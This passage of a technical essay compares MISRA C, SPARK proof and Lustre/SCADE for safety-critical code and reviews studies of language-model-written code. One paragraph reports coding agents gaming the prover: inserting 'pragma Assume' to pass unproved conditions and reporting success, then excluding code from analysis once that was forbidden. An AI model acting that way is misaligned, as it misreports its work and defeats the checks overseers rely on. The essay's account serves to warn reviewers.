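The single-exit rule did even worse in the television component, with 591 violations and no hits. It is the predecessor of Rule 15.5, which MISRA disapplied by default in 2025, so the working group eventually agreed with the critics about this rule.

The 15 per cent figure is the weak point of the argument, because it comes from Adams's study of repairs to real faults, which can be difficult. Adding a pair of brackets or a missing declaration is much easier, and Boogerd and Moonen did not know the actual risk of such changes in the driver. If the risk were 1 per cent, more than half of the 72 rules would pass.

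Hatton (2005), in *Language subsetting in an industrial context*, had already made a similar argument from different data. He checked seven commercial packages, totalling about 135,000 lines, against most of the rules in the 1998 and 2004 editions of MISRA C. The packages included an engine management system and a satellite communication system. He assumed about eight detectable faults per 1,000 lines, an average from earlier measurements. He calculated that even if MISRA C caught all of these, there would be about 50 false alarms for each real fault under the 1998 edition and 35 under the 2004 edition.

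Let f be the number of real faults that a checker reports, g the number of false alarms, and p the risk that a correction introduces a fault. Correcting everything removes the f faults and introduces p(f + g) new ones, so the program gets worse if

p(f + g) > f

With f = 8, g = 280 and Adams's p = 0.15, the developers would replace eight faults with 43. The number of faults would fall only if p were below 2.8 per cent. Hatton concluded that both editions were "far too noisy to be of any real use" unless projects deviated from them carefully and selectively.

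Hatton counted the violations but did not examine which of them were faults. The figure of eight comes from other code. He had also published a smaller subset of his own, so he was not a neutral judge.

Some MISRA C rules do flag safe code. Hatton points out that the 2004 edition forbids `float32 = 1.5;` because 1.5 has a wider type than the variable, even though the conversion is safe. But a noisy rule can still be useful. The rule he ranked noisiest in that edition, on implicit integer conversions, was among the ten that located faults in NXP's television component.

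### The case for prevention

Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2018), in *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role in the Development*, reply that MISRA C is for preventing errors, which has little in common with finding them. A violation need not be an error. For example, a program may have to convert an integer to a pointer to reach a hardware register, though the same conversion is dangerous elsewhere. The programmer may make the conversion if it is necessary and safe, and if a colleague can quickly see that it is both. On this view, MISRA C is mainly a way of organising code review.

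This means that the three authors would prefer simpler code to code that scatters a variable's assignments across nested loops, even if a tool could prove that the program always sets the variable before reading it. Their reason is that a reviewer also has to check that the initial value is correct. If that takes more than a minute or so per variable, they consider the code too complicated. A count of hits doesn't measure how much easier simpler code is to review, but the authors don't measure it either, and two of them work at BUGSENG, which sells a MISRA checker.

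Timing also matters, because Adams's figure applies to people who edit existing code. If programmers follow the rules from the first line, they have no old violations to correct and nothing to retest. In their classification of the guidelines, Bagnara and colleagues say that MISRA C is most beneficial when a project enforces it from the start, or at least before review and unit testing. They admit that many projects start enforcing it much later and then face a backlog of violations.

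The two sides therefore disagree less about old code than they seem to, since MISRA itself is wary of rewriting proven code. The argument from Adams mostly doesn't apply to new code. A poor rule still has drawbacks there, such as the extra variable that a single exit requires in the slip function.

Another objection is that consumer television code is a weak test of safety-critical practice. The fault reports at NXP covered less than a year of development and included only faults that somebody noticed. Many MISRA rules are meant to prevent failures that testing rarely triggers, such as a stack overflow that occurs only when one error handler calls another. If the project ends before such a failure occurs, the violation is counted as a false alarm. The NXP data can therefore be used to identify rules that would have saved NXP some debugging, but not rules that would prevent a brake failure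 that occurs once in ten million hours of driving.

But if the NXP projects are a poor test of MISRA C, they aren't evidence for it either. A better study would compare projects that followed the rules from the start with similar projects that did not, and count the faults that appeared in service. No such study seems to exist. The closest earlier work Boogerd and Moonen found was Basalaj's comparison of 18 projects, in which 12 of nearly 900 types of warning were associated with more faults. With so many types, chance alone could easily produce 12 such associations.

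The case for many of the rules therefore still rests on reasoning about C, which is enough to show, for example, that reading an uninitialised variable is a bad idea. For projects without a contractual duty to comply, Bagnara and colleagues suggest enforcing the rules against misuse of the language first, and then those against code that is easily misread. Like the NXP researchers, they would start with only some of the rules, but they would choose them for the reasons behind them rather than for their hit rates.

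### Code written by language models

Little has been measured since on whether violations go with faults. The recent work counts violations in code written by language models.

Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked five free chatbots for C++ code that computes checksums and is "100% compliant" with MISRA C++, the C++ counterpart to MISRA C. The programs were 52 to 69 lines long, and a checker for the 2008 edition reported violations in all of them, from 13 in DeepSeek's, which did not compile, to 67 in Meta AI's.

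This amounts to roughly 220 to 1,290 violations per 1,000 lines. Hatton's figures imply nearly 300 for commercial C under the 2004 edition. Most of the chatbots were therefore perhaps not much worse than people, although the languages, rules and tools differ. Umer tested one small program per chatbot and had no human programmers for comparison.

The details support Hatton's complaint about noise. Of the 18 violations in ChatGPT's program, 12 came from one line of test data, which stores eight constants in an array of bytes, and each constant fits in a byte. The checksum algorithms broke only one required rule, and ChatGPT corrected this when Umer pointed it out.

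Better instructions may help models comply with MISRA rules. The preprint *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* reports that reduction with condensed versions of the wordy rule texts. It covers 26 C++ tasks and four models, with 20 runs per condition, and checks the results against the 2023 edition of MISRA C++.

Code with fewer violations is not necessarily better code. In *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, a student report from Middle East Technical University, Öztop (2026) tested both whether code from six AI assistants worked and whether it complied with MISRA C:2012. The assistants wrote a simple checksum and a harder routine that encodes data for transmission. Gemini's checksum code averaged 0.3 violations. The encoding routine had many more, especially of the single-exit rule.

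Claude's code had the fewest violations overall but was often broken. ChatGPT's code passed every functional test, but it included unrequested features that added violations. Two tasks are too few to rank the models, but they show that code with few violations can still fail. This is expected, because an encoder can obey every rule the checker covers and still send the wrong bytes.

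## What does SPARK remove from Ada, and what can then be proved?

SPARK removes the Ada features that make a program's meaning ambiguous or a proof about it impractical. A tool can then try to prove that no input can cause a run-time error and that the program fulfils any contracts the developer has written.

SPARK came out of the University of Southampton in the 1980s. Most systems programmers used C at the time, but its pointers seemed too difficult for proof tools to handle, so SPARK's designers chose Ada instead (Chapman, Dross and colleagues, 2024, *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness*).

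*The Value of Verification*, by King, Hammond and colleagues, lists the design aims for SPARK. Every program should have exactly one meaning, and a formal description of the whole language should be fairly simple. A tool should be able to tell from the text alone whether a program obeys the rules. Proof should be practical for programs of industrial size, and developers should be able to work out, before a program runs, how much time and memory it will need. The language also had to remain rich enough for real systems, which makes all the other aims harder to meet.

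### What SPARK leaves out

Side effects in expressions were among the first features SPARK removed from Ada. Suppose the brake controller computes `Car_Speed - Wheel_Speed`, where both are functions, and `Car_Speed` also resets a filter that `Wheel_Speed` reads. Ada lets the compiler choose which function to call first, so the same line can give two different results. In SPARK, evaluating an expression changes nothing, so the order doesn't affect the result.

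Aliasing means that two names refer to the same variable. Suppose a procedure adds `W` to `Total` and then sets `W` to zero. If a caller passes the same variable for both, the variable ends up as either zero or twice its original value, depending on which parameter the compiler copies back last. SPARK rejects the call. When a program has no pointers, a tool can detect aliasing by comparing the names at each call.

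That comparison fails with pointers, because two pointers with different names may refer to the same memory location. Exceptions add a hidden exit to almost every statement, and a proof has to cover every exit. The SPARK of the 1990s excluded both, along with recursion, tasks (parts of a program that run concurrently), unconditional jumps and generics (templates for code that works with several types).

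Many of these features have since come back under control:

| Feature | SPARK in the 1990s | SPARK today |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects in expressions | No | No |
| Aliasing that could change a result | No | No |
| Generics | No | Yes, since SPARK 2014 |
| Tasks | No | Yes, with restrictions that make their timing predictable |
| Recursion | No | Yes; the developer can state a measure that shrinks with each call, to prove that the calls end |
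| Pointers | No | Yes, with ownership |
| Exceptions | No | Yes, if the procedure's contract allows for them |

Under ownership, only one pointer at a time may be used to change a piece of data. After the assignment `B := A`, the program may no longer use `A` to reach the data. The program can also lend the data to another pointer temporarily or let other pointers read it. AdaCore's *SPARK 20 Release Notes* compare this to the equivalent rules in Rust. Ownership allows lists and trees but not doubly linked lists, in which each element would have two pointers to it. The first version did not check for memory leaks, but the current one does.

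Because SPARK now allows programs to allocate memory as they run and to use recursion, its rules no longer guarantee a bound on memory use. A brake controller project that uses today's SPARK would therefore need its own rules against both, much like the ones in MISRA C.

### Contracts on one small procedure

Here is a procedure that decides whether to release the brake on one wheel. Speeds are in tenths of a kilometre per hour.

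```ada
subtype Speed   is Integer range 0 .. 4_000;
subtype Percent is Integer range 0 .. 100;

Threshold : Percent := 20;

procedure Check_Wheel (V, W : in Speed; Release : out Boolean)
  with Global  => (Input => Threshold),
       Depends => (Release => (V, W, Threshold)),
       Pre     => V > 0,
       Post    => Release = (100 * (V - W) > Threshold * V);
```

`Global` lists the outside variables that the procedure uses. Here the procedure may read the threshold but not change it. `Depends` states which inputs affect each output. If the programmer types `V - V` instead of `V - W` in the body, the result no longer depends on the wheel's speed, and the tool reports that the code doesn't match the contract. This check, called flow analysis, needs no theorem prover.

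`Pre` is the precondition, which the caller must meet. `Post` is the postcondition, which the procedure guarantees when it returns. The postcondition above expresses the slip formula without division. The slip exceeds the threshold exactly when 100 × (V − W) is greater than the threshold times V.

An obvious body for the procedure is this line:

```ada
Release := 100 * (V - W) / V > Threshold;
```

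The division is safe because V is greater than zero. Nothing overflows, because 100 × 4,000 is 400,000, which fits in a 32-bit integer. But the postcondition doesn't always hold. At a car speed of 100 km/h and a wheel speed of 79.5 km/h, the slip is 20.5 per cent. Integer division rounds this down to 20, which isn't greater than the threshold, so the brake stays on. So the tool cannot prove the postcondition, and the engineers have to decide whether the rounding is acceptable. If it isn't, they can use the postcondition's comparison in the body too.

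Every call to the procedure must satisfy the precondition. In IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019), a program calls the procedure to replace one character in a five-character string, first at position 2 and then at position 10. The tool proves that the first call is valid and reports that the second might not be, with 10 as the offending value.

### Proving that an average does not overflow

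The average of two integers is a good example of a run-time error that looks impossible:

```ada
function Average (A, B : Integer) return Integer is
begin
   return (A + B) / 2;
end Average;
```

The average always lies between A and B, so it fits in an integer, but the sum may not. The largest 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647. If A and B are both 2,000,000,000, their sum is 4,000,000,000, and the program fails before it gets to the division.

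The proof tool for SPARK, GNATprove, generates a formula for each operation that might go wrong. Such a formula is called a verification condition. For the addition, it has to show that

−2³¹ ≤ A + B ≤ 2³¹ − 1

for every A and B between −2³¹ and 2³¹ − 1. GNATprove first translates the function into Why3, an intermediate language for program proof. Why3 then passes the formula to automatic solvers such as cvc5, Z3 and Alt-Ergo. A solver searches for values that satisfy all the assumptions but violate the conclusion. If it can show that there are none, the operation is safe for all inputs. Here there are plenty, for example A = B = 2,000,000,000.

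The developer then gets a message. In AdaCore's *Basic Examples*, the message for a procedure that adds 1 to X contains the operation that might overflow, a value of X for which it does, the 32-bit limit, and advice to mention X in a precondition. A University of Edinburgh handout on the tool shows that a single division by B can produce two messages, one because B might be zero and one because the quotient might overflow. The quotient overflows when −2,147,483,648 is divided by −1, because the result, 2,147,483,648, is one more than the largest 32-bit signed integer.

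For the average, the obvious precondition is that A + B must not exceed the largest integer. That doesn't work, because SPARK contracts are executable code and the sum in the contract overflows too. It would also forbid callers to average two large numbers. It's better to change the formula, as Microsoft's *On finding the average of two unsigned integers without overflow* (2022) does for integers that cannot be negative:

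```ada
function Average (A, B : Integer) return Integer
  with Pre  => 0 <= A and A <= B,
       Post => A <= Average'Result and Average'Result <= B
is
begin
   return A + (B - A) / 2;
end Average;
```

Now each operation is safe:

1. B − A is at least 0 because A ≤ B, and at most B because A ≥ 0, so it fits.
2. Half of B − A is between 0 and B − A. The divisor is 2, so it is never zero.
3. Adding A gives at most A + (B − A), which is B, and B fits.

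When A and B are both 2,000,000,000, the function computes 2,000,000,000 + 0. The precondition is necessary because the subtraction overflows when A is −2,000,000,000 and B is 2,000,000,000.

To prove a postcondition, the tool can work backwards through the code. Suppose the programmer had written the function in two steps, `Half := (B - A) / 2` and then `Result := A + Half`, and the goal is Result ≤ B. Substituting the second step into the goal gives A + Half ≤ B, and substituting the first gives A + (B − A) / 2 ≤ B. This contains only the inputs, and the solver has to derive it from the precondition.

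Loops are harder because the tool can't determine how many times they run. The developer usually has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the same point in every iteration. The tool proves it for the first iteration, then proves that if it holds in one iteration, it holds in the next. *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* (Cramer and McIntyre, 2025) gives the example of a procedure that doubles X by adding 2 to the result X times. Its invariants are that the result is twice the count so far and that the count is less than X.

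Their invariants are true as long as nothing overflows, but the procedure has no precondition. If X is 2,000,000,000, the result overflows a little more than halfway through the loop. With a precondition that X is at most 1,073,741,823, the invariants are enough to prove that the result never overflows.

### Checking one subprogram at a time

When GNATprove checks a subprogram that calls another, it normally uses only the other's contract. In an example from AdaCore's *Proof of Program Integrity*, a program sets X to two below the largest integer, calls a procedure that adds 1 to X, then adds 1 more itself. This never overflows, but because the procedure has no postcondition, GNATprove allows for any value of X after the call and reports a possible overflow. Adding a postcondition that the procedure increases X by 1 removes the warning.

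This is more work for the developer, but it allows proof to scale. Suppose a program calls 20 procedures in turn, each with two paths. The whole program has about a million paths (2²⁰), but the procedures checked separately have only 40 in total. If a programmer rewrites a procedure without changing its contract, the proofs of its callers remain valid. A team can also prove code that calls procedures nobody has written yet, and run thousands of proofs in parallel.

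To save effort, GNATprove can copy a small private subprogram without a contract into its callers, and it can unroll a loop with few iterations. Both techniques make the formulas it has to prove longer, so they only work on a small scale.

### From stone to platinum

Developers don't have to prove everything. SPARK's suppliers distinguish five levels of assurance, each of which includes the ones above it in this table:

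| Level | What the developer knows | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code is valid SPARK. | Rewriting code that uses excluded features |
| Bronze | The program sets every variable before reading it, and there is no harmful aliasing. | Flow analysis, which is automatic; flow contracts if wanted |
| Silver | There are no run-time errors. | More precise types, some preconditions and loop invariants |
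| Gold | Selected key properties hold. | Contracts for those properties, and hints for the solvers |
| Platinum | Every subprogram meets a complete specification. | Full contracts, and often more proof code than program |

Bronze-level analysis is enough to determine whether `read_speed` sets its variable, which a MISRA C checker often cannot do. In SPARK, the parameter would have the mode `out`, which requires the procedure to set it on every path. The tool checks this without analyzing the caller.

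Chapman, Dross and colleagues regard Silver as the default minimum, because it adds a lot of assurance for little extra work. It rules out overflows like the one that destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket. Once a program reaches Silver, developers can also switch off Ada's run-time checks to make it faster. The largest example they give is iFACTS, a set of tools for British air traffic controllers that came into service in 2011. Its more than 200,000 lines of SPARK produced over 120,000 verification conditions for run-time errors alone.

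Most such conditions need no human help. In a SPARK project with 152,927 conditions, the prover handled 151,026 unaided and another 1,701 after engineers added rules to it (Chapman 2015, in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 34, Issue 16*). People reviewed the other 200, about one in 800, by hand. Someone else on the mailing list pointed out that such reviews take days.

At Gold, a developer might prove that an alarm sounds whenever a sensor reading leaves its safe range. Platinum requires this kind of specification for everything, which takes much more work. The developer writes ghost code, which exists only for the proof and is left out by the compiler. For a library of red-black trees, a kind of search tree, the contracts were twice as long as the program and the ghost code five times as long. If only one of the solvers can prove a condition, a small change to the program or the tool may also break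 the proof.

Platinum proofs may replace some unit tests if the certifier agrees. Few projects reach the Platinum level, but the best-documented project did for its critical parts.

### Evidence from projects

The SHOLIS system advises the crews of British naval ships on whether a helicopter can safely take off or land. It compares wind and other sensor readings with the limits for each helicopter and raises an alarm if a reading exceeds a limit. King and colleagues describe how Praxis Critical Systems, then the supplier of SPARK, built the software in the 1990s. The engineers first wrote a specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and proved properties of it by hand. Then they wrote the program in SPARK and proved that its safety-critical part met the specification. They also proved that none of the software could cause a run-time error.

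The program has about 14,000 statements. It also has 20,000 lines of proof contracts and 54,000 lines of flow contracts, although the engineers deliberately spread the flow contracts over many lines. There were about 9,000 verification conditions, of which 5,900 concerned run-time errors. The tools proved three quarters of all the conditions automatically.

The team recorded how many faults each phase found and how much of the project's 19 person-years it took:

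| Phase | Share of faults | Share of effort | Faults per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Z specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| Unit testing | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Code proof | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| System validation testing | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |

Code proof therefore found faults at about twice the rate of unit testing, even though much of the unit testing came first and had already removed the easier ones. The engineers examined a sample of the faults from unit testing and found that proof would have caught those too. One serious fault, which only the proof revealed, let a developer put the finished system into an invalid state by pressing a few buttons.

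Proof compares less favourably when the faults are weighed by how much they mattered. Most of the faults that code proof found were run-time errors in very unlikely circumstances, while unit testing found several that could have occurred in normal use. Two of these were in critical calculations with fractions, where SPARK's model of arithmetic was too crude to detect rounding errors. The specification proofs had the advantage of coming before any other check. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Praxis, and nobody built a second SHOLIS without proof for comparison.

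Proofs take much less machine time now than they did then. Grazebrook (2016), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 44, Issue 32*, quotes a later paper by SPARK developers who reran the SHOLIS proofs on a 2013 computer. The rerun took 11 minutes and left 440 conditions unproved, compared with weeks and 2,200 unproved conditions in the original project. He notes that these figures don't measure how much of the engineers' time faster proof would save.

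The other famous case is the mission computer of the C-130J, Lockheed's modernised Hercules transport aircraft. About 80 per cent of its core software is in SPARK. Chapman, who worked for Praxis, reports in *Industrial Experience with SPARK* that Lockheed saved 80 per cent of the budget for the most demanding kind of test required in avionics. At that point the developers had used only flow analysis, not proof. Chapman also credits Lockheed's mature processes, its formal requirements, and test cases generated from those requirements. The Praxis Critical Systems brochure *SPARK* makes a stronger claim, of a tenth of the errors found in ordinary Ada, which had a tenth of those in C.

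Figures from outside the company show a smaller advantage. *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) tabulates the anomalies that analysts found in military avionics software. German worked for QinetiQ, which advised the British defence ministry.

| Language | Anomalies per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| C, average range | 26 to 167 |
| Ada, average | 25 |
| Ada, best (automatically generated) | 4.8 |
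| SPARK, average | 4 |

In this comparison, SPARK has about a sixth as many anomalies as average Ada, and only slightly fewer than the best generated Ada. Only about 1 per cent of all anomalies had safety implications.

In the mailing-list thread *Thorough Test Suite?*, Ellims (2019) asks whether SPARK was better or its programmers were. Dewi Daniels, who led one of the teams that analysed the C-130J, adds there that most of the software his colleagues examined had not yet been tested, but according to the Praxis brochure the analysis came after certification. Daniels also analysed the worst of the C programs, which had 500 anomalies per 1,000 lines. He recalls that its design didn't match the requirements and its code didn't match the design, problems that no language subset would have fixed. He puts the mission computer at 4 anomalies per 1,000 lines, the same as German's average for SPARK,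 so that average may come from this one program.

Chapman describes a control system at the highest integrity level whose developers generated Ada from design diagrams and planned to convert it to SPARK after testing. The generated code made all data global and broke some of SPARK's rules, so the conversion required late changes. Progress slowed, and the system did not meet its requirements. Like MISRA C, SPARK seems to take much less work when a project adopts it from the start.

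Tokeneer, a system that controls access to a secure room by fingerprint or similar means, demonstrated for the US National Security Agency that formal methods are practical. More recently, the chipmaker NVIDIA has adopted SPARK for some of its critical software. But these users are still exceptions. White, Matthews and Chapman, who all worked for the company that succeeded Praxis, concede in *Formal verification* (2017) that formal techniques remain in an industrial niche.

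I would expect real benefits from SPARK on this evidence, but not a reliable factor of ten.

### Contracts and proofs written by language models

Much of the effort of using SPARK goes into writing invariants, contracts and hints for the solvers. Language models can now do much of this writing, and the solvers can check the result whether or not the model is reliable.

Cramer and McIntyre took 16 programs with complete proofs and removed some or all of the loop invariants and assertions, which gave 71 test cases. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had to restore enough of them for GNATprove to succeed. It did so in 36 cases (51 per cent) across five experiments, each with up to 12 attempts per case. In the best single experiment it solved 24 cases, and 26 when the researchers repeated it. The model was best at restoring a single assertion (7 out of 7) and much worse when all the invariants and assertions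 were missing (5 out of 14). It did not write any preconditions or postconditions, so people still had to specify what the programs should do.

Newer models do far more. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had coding agents write security software in SPARK, including encryption routines and network protocols. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, contracts and proof hints, ran GNATprove, and used its messages to correct their work. Philipp gave general directions and reviewed the results but wrote no code. The collection has 77,700 lines, and GNATprove proved all of its 49,280 verification conditions. About a tenth of those conditions belong to a data structure that people had written.

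He estimates that supervising this work took 20 to 40 times less time than doing it by hand would have. The factor of 40 comes from FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Philipp spent about six hours on supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a comparable program and proof. The factor of 20 allows for review and for developing the agents' instructions. Three of the programs together took 16 hours and cost 150 euros in model fees.

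This is a single comparison with one junior developer, which Philipp calls illustrative, and it concerns a Silver proof. Only some of the simpler routines are proved to compute the right result, and none of the protocols are. Still, even a fivefold saving would make SPARK practical for more projects.

The agents also cheated. When one couldn't prove some conditions in an encryption routine, it inserted `pragma Assume`, which makes GNATprove accept a statement without proof, and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded parts of the code from analysis. He could not ban that automatically, because code that interacts with the operating system legitimately needs it, so human reviewers have to look for both tricks. The prompt in Cramer and McIntyre's experiment did not forbid `pragma Assume`, so some of the 36 successes could in principle have relied on it.

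### A proof is only as good as its contract

The postcondition for the average requires only that the result lie between A and B, so a function that always returns A satisfies it. GNATprove would correctly prove that this function meets its contract, because the contract doesn't require the result to be the average. A system trained to satisfy a weak contract might well find this kind of shortcut. A complete postcondition would require the result to equal (A + B) / 2, using SPARK's library of unbounded integers so that the sum in the contract cannot overflow.

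In a real project, it's harder to see what the contract is missing. Philipp's agents wrote a program for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login that derives its encryption keys from several values in a fixed order. An agent swapped two of those values. GNATprove still proved every condition, since none of them specified the order. The program connected to a standard SSH server, but the first encrypted message failed. In FrodoKEM, a routine packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The official test data for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

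Both faults were found because the program had to agree with something its author had not written. Tests that the agent writes itself offer less protection, because the same misunderstanding may affect the code, the contract and the test. People make the same kind of mistake. In SHOLIS, many of the faults found during system validation originated in the requirements or in their translation into Z, and the code implemented them faithfully.

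A proof also rests on assumptions outside the program. The contracts for device drivers must describe the real hardware, and the compiler must translate the code correctly. During SHOLIS, the engineers found that their compiler sometimes allocated memory at run time for code that needed none under SPARK's rules. Ada's rules allowed this, so the engineers wrote a script to search the compiled program for such cases.

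The contracts also don't limit how long the code takes to run. A brake controller could meet every contract in its code and still act too late to stop the wheel from locking. King and colleagues report that the SHOLIS team used a separate tool to count the most statements each subprogram could execute, multiplied that count by a typical time per statement, and confirmed the estimates by measurement.

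## How do Lustre and SCADE bound memory and the work done per cycle?

Lustre and SCADE, unlike SPARK, limit memory and the number of steps per cycle through the design of the language. A program consists of equations that the controller evaluates once per cycle. The compiler accepts them only if it can determine in advance how much memory they need and in what order to evaluate them.

Researchers in Grenoble designed Lustre for control engineers, who already drew their systems as block diagrams, networks of boxes that add, compare or delay signals. *The Synchronous Data Flow Programming Language LUSTRE* (Halbwachs, Caspi and colleagues, 1991) treats such a diagram as a set of equations that a computer can run. In the mid-1990s the Grenoble laboratory Verimag and the software firm Verilog began to build SCADE on top of Lustre, with support from Airbus and the electrical manufacturer Merlin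 Gerin. According to *Scade 6*, by Colaço, Pagano and Pouzet, SCADE's language was essentially Lustre with a graphical editor until 2008. *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (2026) notes that Lustre is still the most used of the classical synchronous languages, mainly through SCADE in aviation.

### Equations over streams

In Lustre, every variable is a stream with one value per cycle. The equation `margin = limit - speed` means that the margin in each cycle equals the limit minus the speed in that cycle. Every variable except the inputs has exactly one equation, and the programmer can write the equations in any order. No later line can overwrite a value, so an engineer only has to look up one equation to see where a value comes from.

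The synchronous model treats each cycle as if it took no time. The program reads all its inputs together and computes all its outputs before anything outside it changes. This simplification is harmless if the computation finishes before the next inputs arrive.

Pouzet (2019), in *Scade 6, a Formal Language for Embedded Software Development*, writes one cycle as

(oₙ, Sₙ₊₁) = f(iₙ, Sₙ)

where iₙ stands for the inputs in cycle n, oₙ for the outputs, and Sₙ for the contents of the memory at the start of the cycle. The compiler has to produce the function f and the initial memory S₀. The controller then applies f again and again.

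A few operators connect one cycle to another. `pre x` is the value that x had in the previous cycle. In the first cycle there is no previous value, so `pre x` is undefined, which Lustre's designers write as *nil*. The arrow supplies a first value: `a -> b` equals a in the first cycle and b in every later one. `x when half` samples x, keeping only the values from cycles in which `half` is true. `current` fills the gaps by repeating the latest sample. With `half = true -> not pre half`, which alternates between true and false, the operators work like this:

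| Cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `x` | 4 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| `pre x` | nil | 4 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| `0 -> pre x` | 0 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| `half` | true | false | true | false | true | false |
| `x when half` | 4 | | 5 | | 6 | |
| `current (x when half)` | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

A blank in the fifth row means that the sampled stream has no value in that cycle, rather than a value of zero. In those cycles the program skips any calculation that uses only that stream. A single brake-control program could therefore check the temperature of the discs once a second and the wheel speeds a hundred times a second.

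### An alarm, worked through

Suppose an alarm should sound when a sensor has been true for three cycles running. In Lustre a subprogram is called a node, and this one needs two equations:

```
node Alarm (sensor: bool) returns (alarm: bool);
var n: int;
let
  n = if sensor then (0 -> pre n) + 1 else 0;
  alarm = n >= 3;
tel
```

The first equation counts how many cycles in a row the sensor has been true. The expression in brackets is the previous count, or 0 in the first cycle.

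| Cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sensor` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `n` | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `alarm` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In cycle 3 the sensor is false, so the count goes back to 0 and the two earlier readings no longer matter. The alarm sounds in cycle 6.

A compiler turns the node into a step function, which the controller calls once per cycle. In C it would look roughly like this:

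```c
typedef struct {
    bool    first;   /* true before the first cycle */
    int16_t pre_n;   /* the count from the previous cycle */
} alarm_memory;

void alarm_step(alarm_memory *m, bool sensor, bool *alarm)
{
    int16_t p = m->first ? 0 : m->pre_n;
    int16_t n = sensor ? p + 1 : 0;

    *alarm   = (n >= 3);
    m->pre_n = n;
    m->first = false;
}
```

The flag `first` implements the arrow, and the variable `pre_n` implements `pre n`. These two variables are the node's only memory, however long it runs. The function contains no loops or function calls. The compiler of Halbwachs and colleagues produces similar code. It can sometimes omit a memory variable when the program can update the old value in place.

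The compiler can instead work out the possible values of the true-or-false memory variables and write separate code for each combination. The first cycle then has its own code, so later cycles don't need to test the flag. Each cycle runs faster, but the program can become very long.

The alarm has a fault, however. If the sensor sticks at true, nothing stops the count from growing. The step function above stores the count in 16 bits, so with the brake controller's ten-millisecond cycle it would pass 32,767 after about five and a half minutes. If it then wrapped round to −32,768, the alarm would fall silent for another five and a half minutes with the sensor still true. The amount of memory is fixed, but the value no longer fits in it. The cure is to stop counting at 3:

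```
  p = 0 -> pre n;
  n = if sensor then (if p < 3 then p + 1 else 3) else 0;
```

### Four checks

Before generating any code, the Scade compiler checks a program's types, clocks, causality and initialisation, in that order, and stops at the first check that fails. The 1991 Lustre compiler already checked for the same kinds of fault.

The type check rejects `n = sensor + 1` because `sensor` is a truth value, not a number. A C compiler accepts that line and treats true as 1. Experts make such slips too. A second paper, *Scade 6* (Colaço, Pagano and colleagues, 2018), contains a counting example whose output is declared as a truth value although its equation adds numbers. The type check also covers arrays, whose sizes the compiler must know. It rejects the product of a matrix with seven columns and a matrix with five rows, and it guarantees that no accepted program reads or writes outside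 an array.

A clock, in these languages, is the condition that determines in which cycles a stream has a value. The clock check rejects this program from Halbwachs and colleagues, which adds a stream to its own half-rate sample:

```
half = true -> not pre half;
y    = x + (x when half);
```

Pairing the values in order of arrival would give the sum a meaning, but the program would have to store more and more values. With the numbers in the table above, the first sum is 4 + 4. The second is 7 + 5, but the 5 doesn't arrive until cycle 3, so the program has to store the 7. The third is 5 + 6 and has to wait until cycle 5. The sampled stream delivers one value for every two of x, so the backlog grows by one value every two cycles. At a hundred cycles per second, the program would be storing 180,000 values after an hour. The engineer probably meant `x + current (x when half)`, which needs to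 store only the latest sample.

To accept a sum, the compiler has to establish that both streams have values in the same cycles. That is undecidable in general, so the compiler compares the text of the two conditions. If one stream is sampled `when (y > z)` and the other `when (z < y)`, Lustre treats the clocks as different and rejects the sum, although the conditions are equivalent. Scade 6 is stricter and compares only names. As with MISRA's decidable rules, the check gives a definite answer, but the programmer has to rewrite some harmless programs.

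The causality check rejects equations that depend on themselves within a cycle, such as `x = 3 * x + 1`. Lustre would have to know x before it could compute x, even though the equation has an algebraic solution, −1/2. Every circular dependency must therefore pass through a `pre`. The count in the alarm passes the check because n depends only on its value in the previous cycle.

This rule, too, rejects programs that would have worked:

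```
x = if c then y else z;
y = if c then z else x;
```

A program might compute x from y and y from z when c is true, but y from x and x from z when c is false. The variables x and y never depend on each other in the same cycle, but Lustre rejects the program because whether a circular dependency can actually occur is undecidable in general.

Adding a `pre` satisfies the check but also changes the calculation. In *The Lustre V6 Reference Manual*, Jahier, Raymond and Halbwachs (2025) try to generate sine and cosine waves with two integrators, each fed by the other. The compiler rejects this loop, so they insert a delay in each direction, then remark that the node "does not work very well". With a frequency setting of 1 and the manual's time step of 0.1, the delays make the waves about 1 per cent taller at every step and more than 80 per cent taller after one full wave. An engineer who adds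 a delay to make a program compile should therefore recheck the mathematics.

Circles can also run through several nodes. The 1991 compiler found these by copying the equations of every node into its caller and searching the combined list. Scade 6 instead summarizes, for each node, which inputs the output needs in the same cycle. Take a node that estimates the distance travelled by adding up speeds. If it adds the previous cycle's speed, its output can safely feed back into whatever computes the speed. If it adds the current cycle's speed, the same connection creates a circle. The compiler can use the summaries to tell the two cases apart, much as GNATprove relies on a procedure's contract instead of its body.

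The initialisation check deals with undefined first values. This equation is meant to detect the moment at which a button goes from up to down:

```
pressed = button and not pre button;
```

In the first cycle `pre button` is nil, so the result of `button and not pre button` could depend on whatever the memory contained. The correct equation is `pressed = false -> (button and not pre button)`, which makes `pressed` false in the first cycle. MISRA's Rule 9.1 forbids the same fault in C, reading a variable before it is set, but no tool can always find it there.

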